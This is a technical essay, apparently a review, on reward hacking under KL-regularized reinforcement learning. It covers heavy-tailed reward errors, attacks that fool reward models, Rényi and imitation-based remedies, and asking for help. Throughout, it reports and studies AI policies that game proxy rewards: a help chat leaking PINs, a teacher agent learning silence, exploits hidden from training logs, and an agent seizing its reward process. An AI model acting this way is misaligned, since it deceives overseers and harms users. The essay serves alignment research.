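A language model with a length limit has finitely many outputs, so its reward has a maximum. Kwa and colleagues therefore treat a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well. An example from an online discussion shows that a finite reward can still make β almost impossible to set. In the example, a reference policy chooses with equal probability among a million ordinary sentences, whose rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and one adversarial sentence, whose reward is 100,000.

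At β = 1, the penalized optimum prints the adversarial sentence practically every time. Keeping it to 1 in 10,000 outputs requires a β of about 21,700. A penalty that strong also stops nearly all useful learning, and the average reward of the ordinary sentences rises only from 50 to 50.04. Discarding every sentence that scores below 99 would keep the adversarial sentence at 1 in 10,000 and raise the ordinary average to 99.5. This filtering uses 4.6 nats of KL divergence, but the optimum under a KL budget of 4.6 nats prints the adversarial sentence about 38% of the time.

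### What happens to true utility

Theorem 2 limits how far true utility can rise along with the proxy reward. If a quantity is light-tailed under the reference, a bounded KL allows only a bounded change in its average, and that change goes to zero as the KL does. Corollary 1 combines this with Theorem 3. When utility is light-tailed and errors make the proxy heavy-tailed, there is a sequence of policies whose proxy reward goes to infinity as their KL goes to zero, while their utility ends up no higher than the reference's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

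In the last row of the table, a bell-curved utility could improve by at most 0.024 standard deviations while the proxy gained 17. The help chat would look much better but solve about as many problems as before. Its average utility could not fall by more than 0.024 standard deviations either, so "catastrophic" here mostly means wasted effort. But if a few replies could cause enormous losses, true utility would have a heavy lower tail. The same construction would then apply to the losses, and a tiny KL would be compatible with an average loss of any size.

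Theorem 4 covers the favorable case, in which error and utility are independent and light-tailed, utility has no upper limit, and the proxy reward varies continuously. Utility at the penalized optimum then goes to infinity as β goes to zero. For example, if error and utility are both normally distributed, the exponential tilt raises the mean of each by its variance divided by β. If their standard deviations are equal, half of the gain in proxy reward is real. If the error's standard deviation is three times as large, only a tenth is real, but utility still rises as β falls.

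Independence is the hardest condition to meet, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real reward models seem to violate it. They also give a counterexample to one natural way of weakening it. Utility follows a standard normal distribution. The error follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 4 when utility is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The proxy is unbiased at every level of utility, and both distributions are light-tailed. Yet the highest proxy rewards all come from large errors, which occur only where utility is at most 1. The paper gives the limit of average utility under strong optimization as 0, but it should be 1, because among outputs with a large error, those with the highest utility have a slight advantage. With either limit, utility stops improving while the proxy continues to rise.

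If the reward error and the goal are dependent, optimizing the reward can also reduce how well the goal is met. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025), which does not assume independence, includes a case in which large errors tend to occur where the goal is poorly met. In that case, the goal averages 1 overall but only about 0.02 among outcomes with an error of 100.

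Kwa and colleagues explain the decline in gold reward that Gao and colleagues measured by a dependence between reward error and utility. Light-tailed errors that were independent of utility would not have produced the decline, so the reward models' errors probably grew in directions that also lowered utility. A company that finds light tails in its reward has therefore ruled out one cause of failure, but not ordinary overoptimization.

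### Searching for heavy tails in reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller one based on Pythia 1.4B. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts that Llama 7B-chat wrote, each up to 133 tokens long.

| Reward model | Texts | Shape of the rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | Random tokens | Close to a bell curve |
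| Starling 7B-alpha | Random tokens | Unclear, with one outlier |
| Starling 7B-alpha | Written by Llama | Close to a bell curve |

The texts Llama wrote matter most because the theorems concern the reward's distribution under the reference policy. But a sample of 16,000 will usually miss anything rarer than about 1 in 16,000, and the low-KL policies in the table rely on outcomes with a probability of one in a billion or less.

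For that reason, they also searched directly for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's own texts, and its log-probability under Llama was −1,340. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise matched Llama would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama. The paper reports that average reward would rise by 0.0257, but its formula, 1% of the difference between 2.2377 and 0.3329, gives 0.019. Adding the two scores instead of subtracting them gives the reported figure.

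The slip doesn't affect the conclusion. With the same KL divergence of 13.35 nats, a policy could sample exclusively from the best 1 in 630,000 of Llama's texts. A policy can exploit an output at low KL divergence only if the output's reward is very large compared with how improbable it is. For this sequence to raise the average reward by 1 at a KL divergence of 0.01 nats, its reward would have to be about 130,000.

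Later attacks have found more extreme scores. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to find text that people recognize as gibberish but that reward models rate very highly. Its attack, TOMPA, converts the attacking model's tokens into other tokens before scoring, so the scored text need not resemble language. One target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, then ranked first on a standard test of reward models. With a random conversion, all 800 gibberish responses scored higher than GPT-5's answers to the same prompts. Token sequences chosen at random scored low, so a sampling test would have missed the problem. These results make the earlier search less reassuring, because it covered only a tiny part of more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences. They don't prove that the rewards are heavy-tailed under an ordinary reference policy, which would hardly ever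 write such text.

### Would training find such a policy?

As Kwa and colleagues note, the theorems prove that bad policies exist, but not that training leads to them. They think it more likely that a fixed penalty would let both reward and KL grow very large, in which case utility could grow too.

They are more pessimistic about a fixed KL budget or a controller that keeps KL near a target. Improving replies and hacking more often both use up KL, but making each hack more extreme increases the reward with little extra KL. In the example with $t^{-3}$, a budget of 0.15 nats allows a gain of 15 if it is used on outcomes above 1,000, and more than 6,000 if it is used on outcomes above a million. Using any of that budget on better answers would give a lower proxy reward than using all of it on extreme hacks.

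Two small experiments deliberately added heavy-tailed errors. One used best-of-n sampling on made-up numbers, with up to 65,536 draws and a utility that varied twice as much as the error in all but the heaviest-tailed case. When the error followed a bell curve, utility rose steadily with more draws. With moderately heavy tails, it rose and later fell, in most cases after 100 to 1,000 draws. In the heaviest-tailed case, where the error had infinite variance, utility never rose much above zero.

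The other experiment trained a language model, Pythia 1B, with PPO. A reward model's score served as true utility, and the proxy reward was that score plus an error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. A controller adjusted the KL penalty coefficient, β, to keep the KL near 0.5. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than usual. Later it wrote little besides "the", and the proxy reward passed a billion. Ziegler and colleagues' controller, raising β by 2% per step, would need over 1,000 steps to make it a billion times larger.

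This exploit was easy to learn because every extra "the" earned more reward, so training could approach it gradually. An isolated exploit is harder to reach. In the $t^{-3}$ example, if the help chat had a million conversations a day, an outcome above 100 would occur about once a day, one above 1,000 about once every three years, and one above a million practically never. The policies with the smallest KL depend on outcomes that training has almost no chance to reinforce directly, although the model might still reach them by generalizing from milder ones.

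When these results first appeared online, a reader objected that extreme rewards would be easy to spot, because a rare episode can change the policy only if its reward is large enough to stand out in the training logs. The objection persuaded the researchers to say that such a policy could be "difficult" to detect, rather than "impossible". They were still concerned about future training methods whose internal steps people cannot inspect.

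The objection is strong for present methods. The policy in the table's last row would differ from the checkpoint in only 1 of 100,000 replies, so average KL would barely rise, but a million conversations would contain about ten rewards above a million. A list of the day's highest rewards would reveal this at once. However, someone has to read the list before the next update, which leaves little time if a new checkpoint comes out every five hours. The list is also less useful when some huge rewards are genuine, as with a business customer who really wants 5,000 phones.

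### Bounded and clipped rewards

The simplest remedy is to bound the reward. If the reward lies between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the gain in average reward to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, which is about 0.012 when the KL is 0.0003 nats. Researchers training agents on Atari games have long clipped each change in score to between −1 and 1. Kwa and colleagues note that clipping would have prevented the collapse into "the".

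Clipping the reward creates a new error when the true stakes are unbounded. A trading agent is one example, since profits and losses in finance are heavy-tailed and the large ones matter most. Suppose a strategy earns 1 on 99% of days and loses 1,000 on the rest. It loses about 9 a day on average, but if daily rewards are clipped to between −1 and 1, it averages a gain of 0.98, and training would reinforce it. A developer could clip only the gains, so that large losses still count in full. The agent would then undervalue rare large gains, which is usually the safer mistake.

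Standard GRPO also bounds rewards, because it rescales them within each group of answers. In a group of four, a rescaled reward can't exceed about 1.7, even if the original reward was a billion. A single extreme reward therefore has limited influence on an update. But in every group, an answer with more uses of "the" would still rank above the others, so training could gradually move toward the same collapse.

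Bounding the reward limits how much reward the policy can gain from an error, but not how much harm the error does. The help chat's reward was bounded, and a small β still made PIN leaks nearly certain.

### A divergence that counts rare actions more

Another remedy keeps the reward and changes the penalty. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose replacing KL with Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable order $\alpha$:

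$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\,\ln\sum_y \pi(y)\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{\alpha-1}.$$

Rényi divergence becomes KL as its order approaches 1. KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, while higher orders average a power of the ratio, so an action whose probability grows ten-thousandfold counts for far more. The order-2 divergence is a simple function of chi-squared divergence. In the $t^{-3}$ example, it rises from 11.5 nats at a threshold of 1,000 to 18.4 nats at a threshold of a million, while KL falls from 0.15 to 0.0003 nats.

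Zhang and colleagues prove a guarantee for rewards whose tails fall at least as fast as $e^{-(t/K)^\theta}$, for some scale $K$ and some $\theta > 0$. These are heavy-tailed when $\theta$ is below 1. For any order above 1, a fixed budget of Rényi divergence then limits how far the average reward can rise above the reference's. A fixed KL budget gives no such limit. The stated constants are loose, though. For $\theta = 0.5$ and order 2, the formula allows a gain of over 300 times the reward's typical scale even at zero divergence, where the true gain must be zero.

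A reward with tail $t^{-3}$ is too heavy for this theorem, but a standard inequality (Hölder's) covers it if the order is high enough. At order 2 it gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[U] \le \sigma\sqrt{e^{D_2}-1},$$

where $\sigma$ is the reward's standard deviation under the reference. With 0.0003 nats of order-2 divergence, the average reward in the example can rise by at most 0.015, a thousandth of what the same amount of KL allowed. The order has to exceed 1.5 for this tail. Below that, the divergence of the constructed policies still shrinks to zero as the threshold rises, just as KL does. Heavier tails need higher orders.

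The policy that maximizes reward within a Rényi budget also has a different shape:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\max\{r(y) - s,\,0\}^{1/(\alpha-1)},$$

where the budget determines the threshold $s$. At order 2, a reply's weight grows in proportion to its reward above $s$, instead of exponentially. Among the million ordinary sentences and the adversarial one, order 2 with $s = 0$ gives the adversarial sentence 1 output in 500 and raises the average reward of the ordinary ones to 66.7. A KL penalty that allowed the adversarial sentence equally often would raise that average only to 50.06.

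For a vetted checkpoint, the main advantage of limiting order-2 divergence instead of KL is that it holds rare acts closer to their original rates, whatever the reward's tails. With a budget of 0.001 nats, the probability of a PIN leak can rise from one in a million to 1 in 4,400 under a KL limit, but only to about 1 in 31,000 under an order-2 limit. An act that starts at one in a billion can reach 1 in 10,500 under KL, but only about one in a million under order 2. The two changes below also rank in the opposite order under order-2 divergence.

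| Change in the help chat | KL | Order-2 divergence |
|---|---|---|
| PIN leaks rise from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100 | 0.082 nats | 4.6 nats |
| The correct roaming price rises from 1% to 50% | 1.61 nats | 3.2 nats |

The drawback is that the guarantee applies to the true divergence, which a company can only estimate from samples. The policy in the last row of the earlier table has an order-2 divergence of 18.4 nats, but almost all of it comes from 1 in 100,000 replies. A batch of 500 conversations would contain none of those replies 99.5% of the time, and the measured divergence would then be close to zero.

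### Tests of Rényi penalties

Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 50,000 prompts. They used a 0.5-billion-parameter reward model as the proxy and a stronger 1.7-billion-parameter one to represent true utility. They set β to 1 and tried whole-number orders from 1 (KL) to 10. Training ran for up to 1,500 steps, and they tested the model on 128 separate prompts every 10 steps.

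The proxy's rewards were not heavy-tailed to begin with, so the experiment stretched them by raising each reward's size to the power of 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign. At a power of 8, a reward of 2 becomes 256 and a reward of 0.5 becomes about 0.004, but the ranking of the answers stays the same. With the KL penalty, the proxy reward generally kept rising as the policy moved away from the reference, while the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. With higher-order penalties, the two scores moved together more consistently.

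To confirm that stretching made the tails heavier, they averaged $e^{-0.4r}$ over the rewards $r$. In the KL run, this average was 1.80 before stretching and 5.77 million afterwards. In the order-2 run, stretching increased it by a factor of about $8 \times 10^{13}$. Because the exponent is negative, these averages measure very low rewards, while reward hacking depends on very high ones.

Another test added heavy-tailed random noise to the rewards, and training with orders 2 to 10 remained stable. This is weaker evidence, because the noise averaged zero for every reply, so there were no replies overrated on average to exploit. The settings listed for this test also don't include a KL run for comparison.

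The most realistic test used the TOMPA attack, in which the extreme rewards come from a reward model's weaknesses. With the KL penalty, the score from the attacked reward model kept rising, while the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell. At orders 2 and 4, both scores tended to rise together and then level off.

These comparisons may partly reflect differences in penalty strength. Rényi divergence never decreases as its order increases, so with β fixed at 1, a higher-order penalty is at least as strong as the KL penalty for any policy. A KL penalty with a larger β might also have prevented some of the collapse. A fairer comparison would tune β separately for each order and compare the best true utility each reaches. Lambert observes that many alternatives to the KL penalty have appeared in research papers and then disappeared in the next generation of models, so a lasting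 advantage would be unusual.

### Which rewards from live use could have heavy tails?

Yes-or-no signals, such as silence, acceptance of a suggestion or a thumbs-up, don't have this particular problem. The risk arises when a company rewards amounts, most obviously amounts of money such as a customer's spending or a trading agent's profit. Time spent in an app and the number of times people share a reply may also have long tails, because a few users or replies account for much of the total.

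A less obvious risk is that a reward defined as a ratio can have a heavy tail even when neither of its parts does. Suppose the phone company rewards problems solved per minute of chat. A chat that ends almost immediately can then get an enormous reward for one solved problem. If the chance of a chat shorter than some small time is proportional to that time, the chance of a reward above $t$ falls only as $1/t$, a much heavier tail than $t^{-3}$. A reply that makes customers hang up at once, wrongly logged as a solved problem, would then earn more reward than any real help. Rewarding solved problems and subtracting a small amount for each minute would avoid this.

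A company can check for such broad tails before learning begins by running the vetted checkpoint and recording its rewards. In the $t^{-3}$ example, a million conversations would typically include a reward of around 100, even though the average is 1.5. The check would miss an isolated exploit such as the adversarial sentence, and the tails may change after release. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) warns that recommendation systems can alter their users' behavior, and that such feedback loops might create heavy tails in the gap between performance in testing and in deployment. The company would therefore have to repeat the check on each new checkpoint, using rewards from its current customers.

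## Novel situations and references learned by imitation

The bounds so far limit how far a policy can move from a reference, but they don't cover how the reference behaves in situations nobody tested. Language models are first trained to imitate people by predicting human text, so in an unfamiliar situation their probabilities are partly guesses about what a person would do. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell argue that an agent trained for reward can exploit these guesses with only a small KL divergence from the reference.

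### Close to the imitator, far from the people

Suppose the phone company trained its help chat to imitate trusted staff, using transcripts in which they never give a PIN to an unverified caller. This training makes the forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{staff}\,\|\,\text{imitator})$, small. The company then lets a policy learn online while keeping $\mathrm{KL}(\text{policy}\,\|\,\text{imitator})$ small. Even with both terms small, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{policy}\,\|\,\text{staff})$ can be large.

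Proposition 1 shows that a policy can be close to the imitator, and the staff can be close to the imitator, while the policy is still far from the staff. Suppose the staff never leak a PIN, the imitator matches them except that it leaks one with a tiny probability $\varepsilon$, and the policy is identical to the imitator. The policy's KL from the imitator is zero, and the staff's KL from the imitator is $-\ln(1-\varepsilon)$, which is about $\varepsilon$. But the policy's KL from the staff is infinite, because the policy sometimes leaks a PIN and the staff never do. This can happen because KL, unlike an ordinary distance, doesn't obey the triangle inequality, which would limit the policy's distance from the staff to the sum of the other two.

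The infinity overstates the harm in this example, since the leak is still very rare. The practical problem is that two small divergences can compound. An imitator within 0.001 nats of the staff in forward KL can leak a PIN in about 1 in 1,000 replies. A policy within 0.1 nats of that imitator can then leak a PIN in 1 in 27 replies.

### How a Bayesian imitator predicts

A Bayesian imitator starts with many hypotheses about how the demonstrator behaves and gives each a weight. After every action it observes, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that the hypothesis assigned to that action, then rescales the weights to sum to one. It predicts the demonstrator's next action by taking the weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions.

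*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* studies an extremely open-minded version, Solomonoff induction. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that output predictions, and a program of $\ell$ bits starts with weight $2^{-\ell}$. The description length $K$ of anything else is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it.

The problem arises even for an imitator with only two hypotheses about how the staff answer messages. Under hypothesis A, they answer every message in the usual way. Hypothesis B is the same, except that the staff send only empty replies from the first Welsh message onward. If this exception takes 10 extra bits to describe, B starts with 1/1,024 of A's weight. Both hypotheses predict the staff's next million chats, all in English, equally well, so the ratio of their weights doesn't change. When the first Welsh message arrives, the imitator gives an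 empty reply a probability of 1 in 1,025, although no staff member has ever sent one.

A policy that switches to empty replies at this point has a KL of $\ln 1{,}025 \approx 6.9$ nats from the imitator, all of it from the first empty reply. The imitator predicts from the whole history, including the policy's own replies. One empty reply rules out A, so the imitator then predicts silence with certainty, and further empty replies add no KL.

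### The cost of switching after a new event

Theorem 1 generalizes this example. Let $E$ be an event that has never happened before, $U$ the reward the agent maximizes, and $v$ any target below the best achievable expected reward. Once $E$ happens, some policy has an expected reward above $v$ and satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi) \le \Delta\ln 2 \text{ nats}, \qquad \Delta = K(E) + K(U) + K(v\,\xi(h)) + d.$$

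Here $\xi$ is the Bayesian imitator, $\xi(h)$ is the probability it gave to the history so far, and $d$ is a constant. The proof has three steps:

1. Take any program in the imitator's set and write a variant. The variant behaves like the original until $E$ happens, then searches for a policy with expected reward above $v$ and follows it. This takes at most $\Delta$ extra bits, so the variant starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the original's weight.
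2. Before $E$, the variant and the original make identical predictions, so no amount of data changes the ratio of their weights. The weights of all the originals sum to one, so the variants together have a weight of at least $2^{-\Delta}$.
3. After $E$, every variant predicts the same high-reward policy. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that this policy gives it. The log-ratio never exceeds $\Delta\ln 2$, so its average, the KL, can't either.

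The paper's printed bound divides $\Delta$ by $\log 2$ instead of multiplying by it. With natural logarithms, the printed bound is still valid but about twice as loose. For a $\Delta$ of 20 bits, the proof gives a bound of 13.9 nats, while the printed formula gives 28.9.

Measuring the divergence differently doesn't remove the problem. The KL in the theorem is the worst case over whatever users write after the event, so its small size doesn't come from averaging over ordinary chats. Step 3 also bounds every probability ratio, so the Rényi divergence of any order is at most $\Delta\ln 2$. The higher-order penalties that help against heavy-tailed rewards would still allow this policy at that budget.

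The amount of training data doesn't appear in the bound. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have yet to occur. Proposition 2 shows that the description length of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Some simple events occur just because time passes. Describing "message number $10^n$" takes roughly as many bits as describing $n$, so describing the trillionth message takes only about 2 bits (1.4 nats) more than describing the thousandth. An agent could imitate its reference until such a message arrives and save its KL budget for afterwards.

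### How much the theorem proves

The theorem proves that a high-reward policy exists within a certain KL of the imitator, but the claim that such a policy would be harmful is a separate premise. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* argues that a capable agent could secure near-maximal reward by taking control of the process that assigns it. A help chat that is rewarded when customers stay silent for 24 hours, and that has access to their accounts, could do something similar on a small scale by blocking them from writing again.

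The size of the bound is also uncertain, because the paper doesn't calculate $d$. It describes $d$ as small because $d$ covers only the code for a search, Bayes' rule and a few conditions. If $\Delta$ were 1,000 bits, the switch would use up to 693 nats. That is far too much for one conversation but not for a lifetime budget, since a help chat that uses 0.001 nats in each of a million daily conversations uses 1,000 nats a day. However, the agent in the theorem has a single endless episode and remembers all of it. A help chat that starts every conversation afresh would use the 6.9 nats again for each customer who writes in Welsh.

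A bigger difference between the theorem and real models is computing time. The program "search all policies for one with a high reward" is short to write but would take impossibly long to run. Solomonoff induction ignores running time, but a real network must produce each token with a fixed amount of computation. A real model might therefore give a fair probability to simple behavior such as silence, and practically none to optimal planning.

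### A teacher that learned to say nothing

The paper's experiment tests whether a real language model allows simple behavior in this way. The base version of Mixtral-8x7B, which had learned only to predict text, served as the reference policy. It also played a student in a written conversation, with the trained agent as the teacher. A sentiment classifier scored each of the student's finished replies from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and the score was the teacher's reward. Each episode ended at 256 tokens.

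The researchers first tried a fixed KL penalty but couldn't find a strength that worked. A penalty that let the teacher learn was too weak to matter once it discovered a strategy with high reward, and a penalty strong enough to stop that strategy also stopped the teacher from learning anything. They switched to a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole episode. At each token, the system mixed the trained policy with Mixtral's probabilities so that the KL stayed within the remaining budget. The budget started at zero and grew to its full size over the first 3 million training steps.

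The researchers did three runs with 20 nats and four with 10, but discarded one of the 10-nat runs because its agent earned much less reward than the others. The 10-nat results therefore show what happens when optimization succeeds, which is the relevant case for safety, but they don't show how often it succeeds.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty replies. The student then tended to do the same, and the classifier gave its empty replies a neutral score of 0.5. Empty turns use very few tokens, so an episode had room for many of them, each with its own reward. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the teacher to change the spacing or reliably keep the student silent, but it still used nearly all of that budget to move toward silence. Most of the KL went into the first few replies, after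 which Mixtral itself tended to continue the pattern.

GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows which teacher it preferred and how often.

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral and the 10-nat teacher | Mixtral, 84.7% | Mixtral, 71.0% |
| Mixtral and the 20-nat teacher | Mixtral, 88.7% | Mixtral, 96.0% |
| The 10-nat and 20-nat teachers | 10 nats, 82.3% | 10 nats, 85.7% |

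The researchers then retrained the agents on 512-token episodes with the same total KL budgets, which halved the KL available per token. The agents gave empty replies about as often as before with a budget of 10 nats and more often with 20, although a developer tracking KL per token would have seen an improvement.

One of the paper's arguments from these results is weaker than it looks. If a policy always follows some pattern and its KL is 10 nats, the reference must follow that pattern at least once in $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$ episodes. The paper finds it implausible that 1 in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps ignoring the student, and concludes that Mixtral probably overestimates such behavior. But the calculation assumes the teacher is always silent, and the 10-nat teacher was silent only part of the time. If half of its episodes had followed the pattern, Mixtral's probability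 for it could have been as low as 1 in 1.9 billion. At 20 nats, even a teacher who is always silent requires a probability of only 1 in 485 million. Better evidence is that staying silent after the first few replies adds little KL, which shows how readily Mixtral continues a simple pattern.

The paper acknowledges that the experiment doesn't test the claim that policies with near-maximal reward are simple. Silence was probably close to optimal for this reward, but it isn't simple for that reason. No unprecedented event triggered the switch, so the idea of an agent that waits for one also remains untested.

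### Why total variation distance does worse

The paper also compares KL with total variation distance to examine whether KL is the wrong measure. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of outcomes. Theorem 2 shows that under a cap on total variation, the only actions that become more likely are those with the highest expected reward. This holds even when the reference is the trusted policy rather than an imitation of it.

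Moving one percentage point of probability uses the same amount of the cap wherever it goes, so the model earns the most reward by moving all the probability the cap allows to the most rewarded outcome, however rare that outcome was. Suppose PIN leaks earned the help chat the most reward, and the staff never leaked a PIN. A cap of 0.01 would still let leaks rise to at least 1 in 100 replies. In that case, any finite limit on KL divergence from the staff's replies would rule the leaks out.

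### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed remedy changes the reference instead of the distance. It uses an imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed to underestimate the probability of every action. The imitator ranks its hypotheses by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. For each action, it then uses the lowest probability that any of the kept hypotheses gives:

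$$\nu_\alpha(a \mid h) = \min_{\nu \in \text{kept}} \nu(a \mid h).$$

When the kept hypotheses disagree, these probabilities add up to less than one. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks the demonstrator to act.

In the Welsh example, the imitator keeps both hypotheses if $\alpha$ is at most 1/1,025. Hypothesis A assigns zero probability to an empty reply, and hypothesis B to a real answer. The minimum probability across the two hypotheses is therefore zero for both kinds of reply, so the imitator hands the customer to a member of staff.

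The guarantee depends on the imitator keeping the true hypothesis. If the truth is among the hypotheses with initial weight $w$, and $\alpha$ is below $\delta w$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the imitator never discards it. The imitator then never gives an action a higher probability than the staff would, so any policy's KL from the imitator is at least as large as its KL from the staff. A budget measured from the imitator therefore also holds for the staff, which resolves the problem raised by Proposition 1. For example, if the staff would never leak a PIN, no policy within a finite budget leaks one.

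The agent also has to be able to ask for help and hand over control, because it may have no way to act within the budget. Cohen and colleagues prove that the cubes of the imitator's probabilities of asking for help have a finite sum over all time. Requests can therefore continue forever but must become less frequent. For example, a probability of $1/\sqrt{t}$ at step $t$ would satisfy this bound, and the imitator would then ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps.

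In a toy version, the imitator learned to pick restaurants for three demanding clients of a travel agency, using about half a million hypotheses and an $\alpha$ of $10^{-14}$. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit. The imitator did far better than the proven limit guarantees. If all the hypotheses start with equal weight, the limit caps the sum of the cubes at about $2\times10^{50}$, which is too high to restrict anything over 32,768 steps.

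For realistic sets of hypotheses, nobody knows how to compute this imitator or approximate it well, so Cohen and colleagues couldn't test it as a reference in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. The true hypothesis must also be in the set, which they call infeasible in many contexts, and choosing $\alpha$ requires an estimate of that hypothesis's initial weight. An ensemble of trained models might stand in for the kept hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless a strong argument shows that the ensemble covers every relevant hypothesis.

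### Related methods and an objection

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes a related method that works with existing models. It combines $k$ models, at least $s$ of which should be safe, but doesn't require knowing which ones. In each round, the method draws an output from a randomly chosen model. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities that the models give it, divided by the average of all $k$ probabilities. If it accepts nothing in $R$ rounds, it abstains. The chance of an unsafe output is at most $R$ times the average chance among the $s$ safest models.

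A company could apply this to just two models, the vetted checkpoint and the policy that learns online, with $s = 1$. If the checkpoint leaks a PIN in one in a million replies and $R$ is 4, the combined system leaks a PIN in at most 4 in a million, however far the learned policy has drifted. A KL budget of 0.001 nats would allow a leak in 1 in 4,400 replies.

The drawback is that the system can abstain often. If the checkpoint quotes the outdated roaming price 99% of the time and the learned policy quotes the correct one 99% of the time, the system abstains in 92% of these cases. Long answers make abstention more likely, since even two harmless language models may give very different probabilities to the same long text. Kalai and colleagues call this a crucial limitation. They tested the method on images from three sources, one of which hid a credit card number in its pictures. Across 30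 prompts, the method never returned a tampered image, and abstentions fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. The test was deliberately easy, because the tampered source gave zero probability to every image except its own.

An agent can also ask for help when a situation is unlike anything it has seen. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) assume that an agent can measure how similar two situations are and that lessons carry over between similar ones. They prove that the agent's average shortfall against its mentor and the rate at which it asks for help both go to zero, even when some mistakes are permanent. But the guarantee weakens quickly as situations take more numbers to describe. Ignoring constants, the bound on the total shortfall over a million steps is about 32,000 when a situation takes one number and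 about 530,000 when it takes ten, and a customer's message would take far more than ten.

Readers who discussed *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* on the forum LessWrong objected that staying close to human behavior works only until people want an AI to do something they can't do themselves. One pointed out that a person can sensibly reward a cure for malaria without recognizing the steps that led to it. The paper acknowledges that its remedy could limit superhuman performance. This matters little for a help chat, since the staff already know how to do the job.

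Another suggestion in that discussion was to measure KL on summaries of conversations as well as on their tokens, because a strange conversation should also have a strange summary. If both measurements use the same reference, the data-processing inequality implies that the KL between summaries can't exceed the KL between full texts. Summaries would therefore help only if their reference probabilities came from another source, such as records of real conversations. For example, a count of how often real teachers say nothing would have shown that the silent teacher was unusual.

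### A vetted checkpoint in untested situations

Theorem 1 doesn't apply directly to a vetted checkpoint. The checkpoint isn't a Bayesian imitator, it has usually been trained further since it learned to predict text, and testers have examined its behavior. In the situations they tested, a KL penalty measures distance from behavior that people approved. In other situations, the checkpoint's small probabilities are left over from training, and nobody judged them acceptable.

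Suppose the phone network fails for the first time since release. The checkpoint usually tells customers it doesn't know when service will return, but 1 in 1,000 of its replies invents a repair time. Customers who believe the invented time stay silent for the day, which gives that reply a reward advantage of 0.4. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy under the penalty invents a repair time in about 1 of 19 replies. If testers had covered outages and the developer had reduced the checkpoint's rate to one in a million, the same penalty would have kept the rate to 1 in 18,000. The penalty uses the checkpoint's probability whether the developer chose it or it arose by accident.

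Some evidence suggests that the small probabilities in language models are unreliable. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) compared models with artificial languages, for which the true probability of each sequence is known. The models consistently underestimated the probability of rare sequences, even with more training data, and gave the missing probability to other sequences. According to *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025), suppressing low-probability tokens when generating text has become standard practice because it improves quality.

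That practice can create a mismatch between the policy testers approved and the one the penalty uses as its reference. If the help chat ran with such a cutoff during testing, testers approved a policy that never produces the suppressed tokens. A KL penalty computed from the full probabilities still lets those tokens become more likely. Applying the cutoff to the reference would forbid them, including any rare words that a better answer might need.

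The Mixtral experiment may overstate the problem for a vetted chat model, however. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* also finds that training models to follow instructions makes their outputs less varied, so unlikely behavior may have less probability left than in a base model. We don't yet know whether a policy could learn to stay silent with as small a KL divergence from a checkpoint approved for release as from Mixtral.

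Better testing can shrink the untested region. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method that takes the openings of real past conversations, has the new model write the next response, and audits the results. This covers many ordinary situations that evaluators wouldn't have thought to write tests for. The method is hardest to use when the model uses tools, because testers may have to reconstruct the state of outside systems. Past conversations also can't include events that haven't happened yet.

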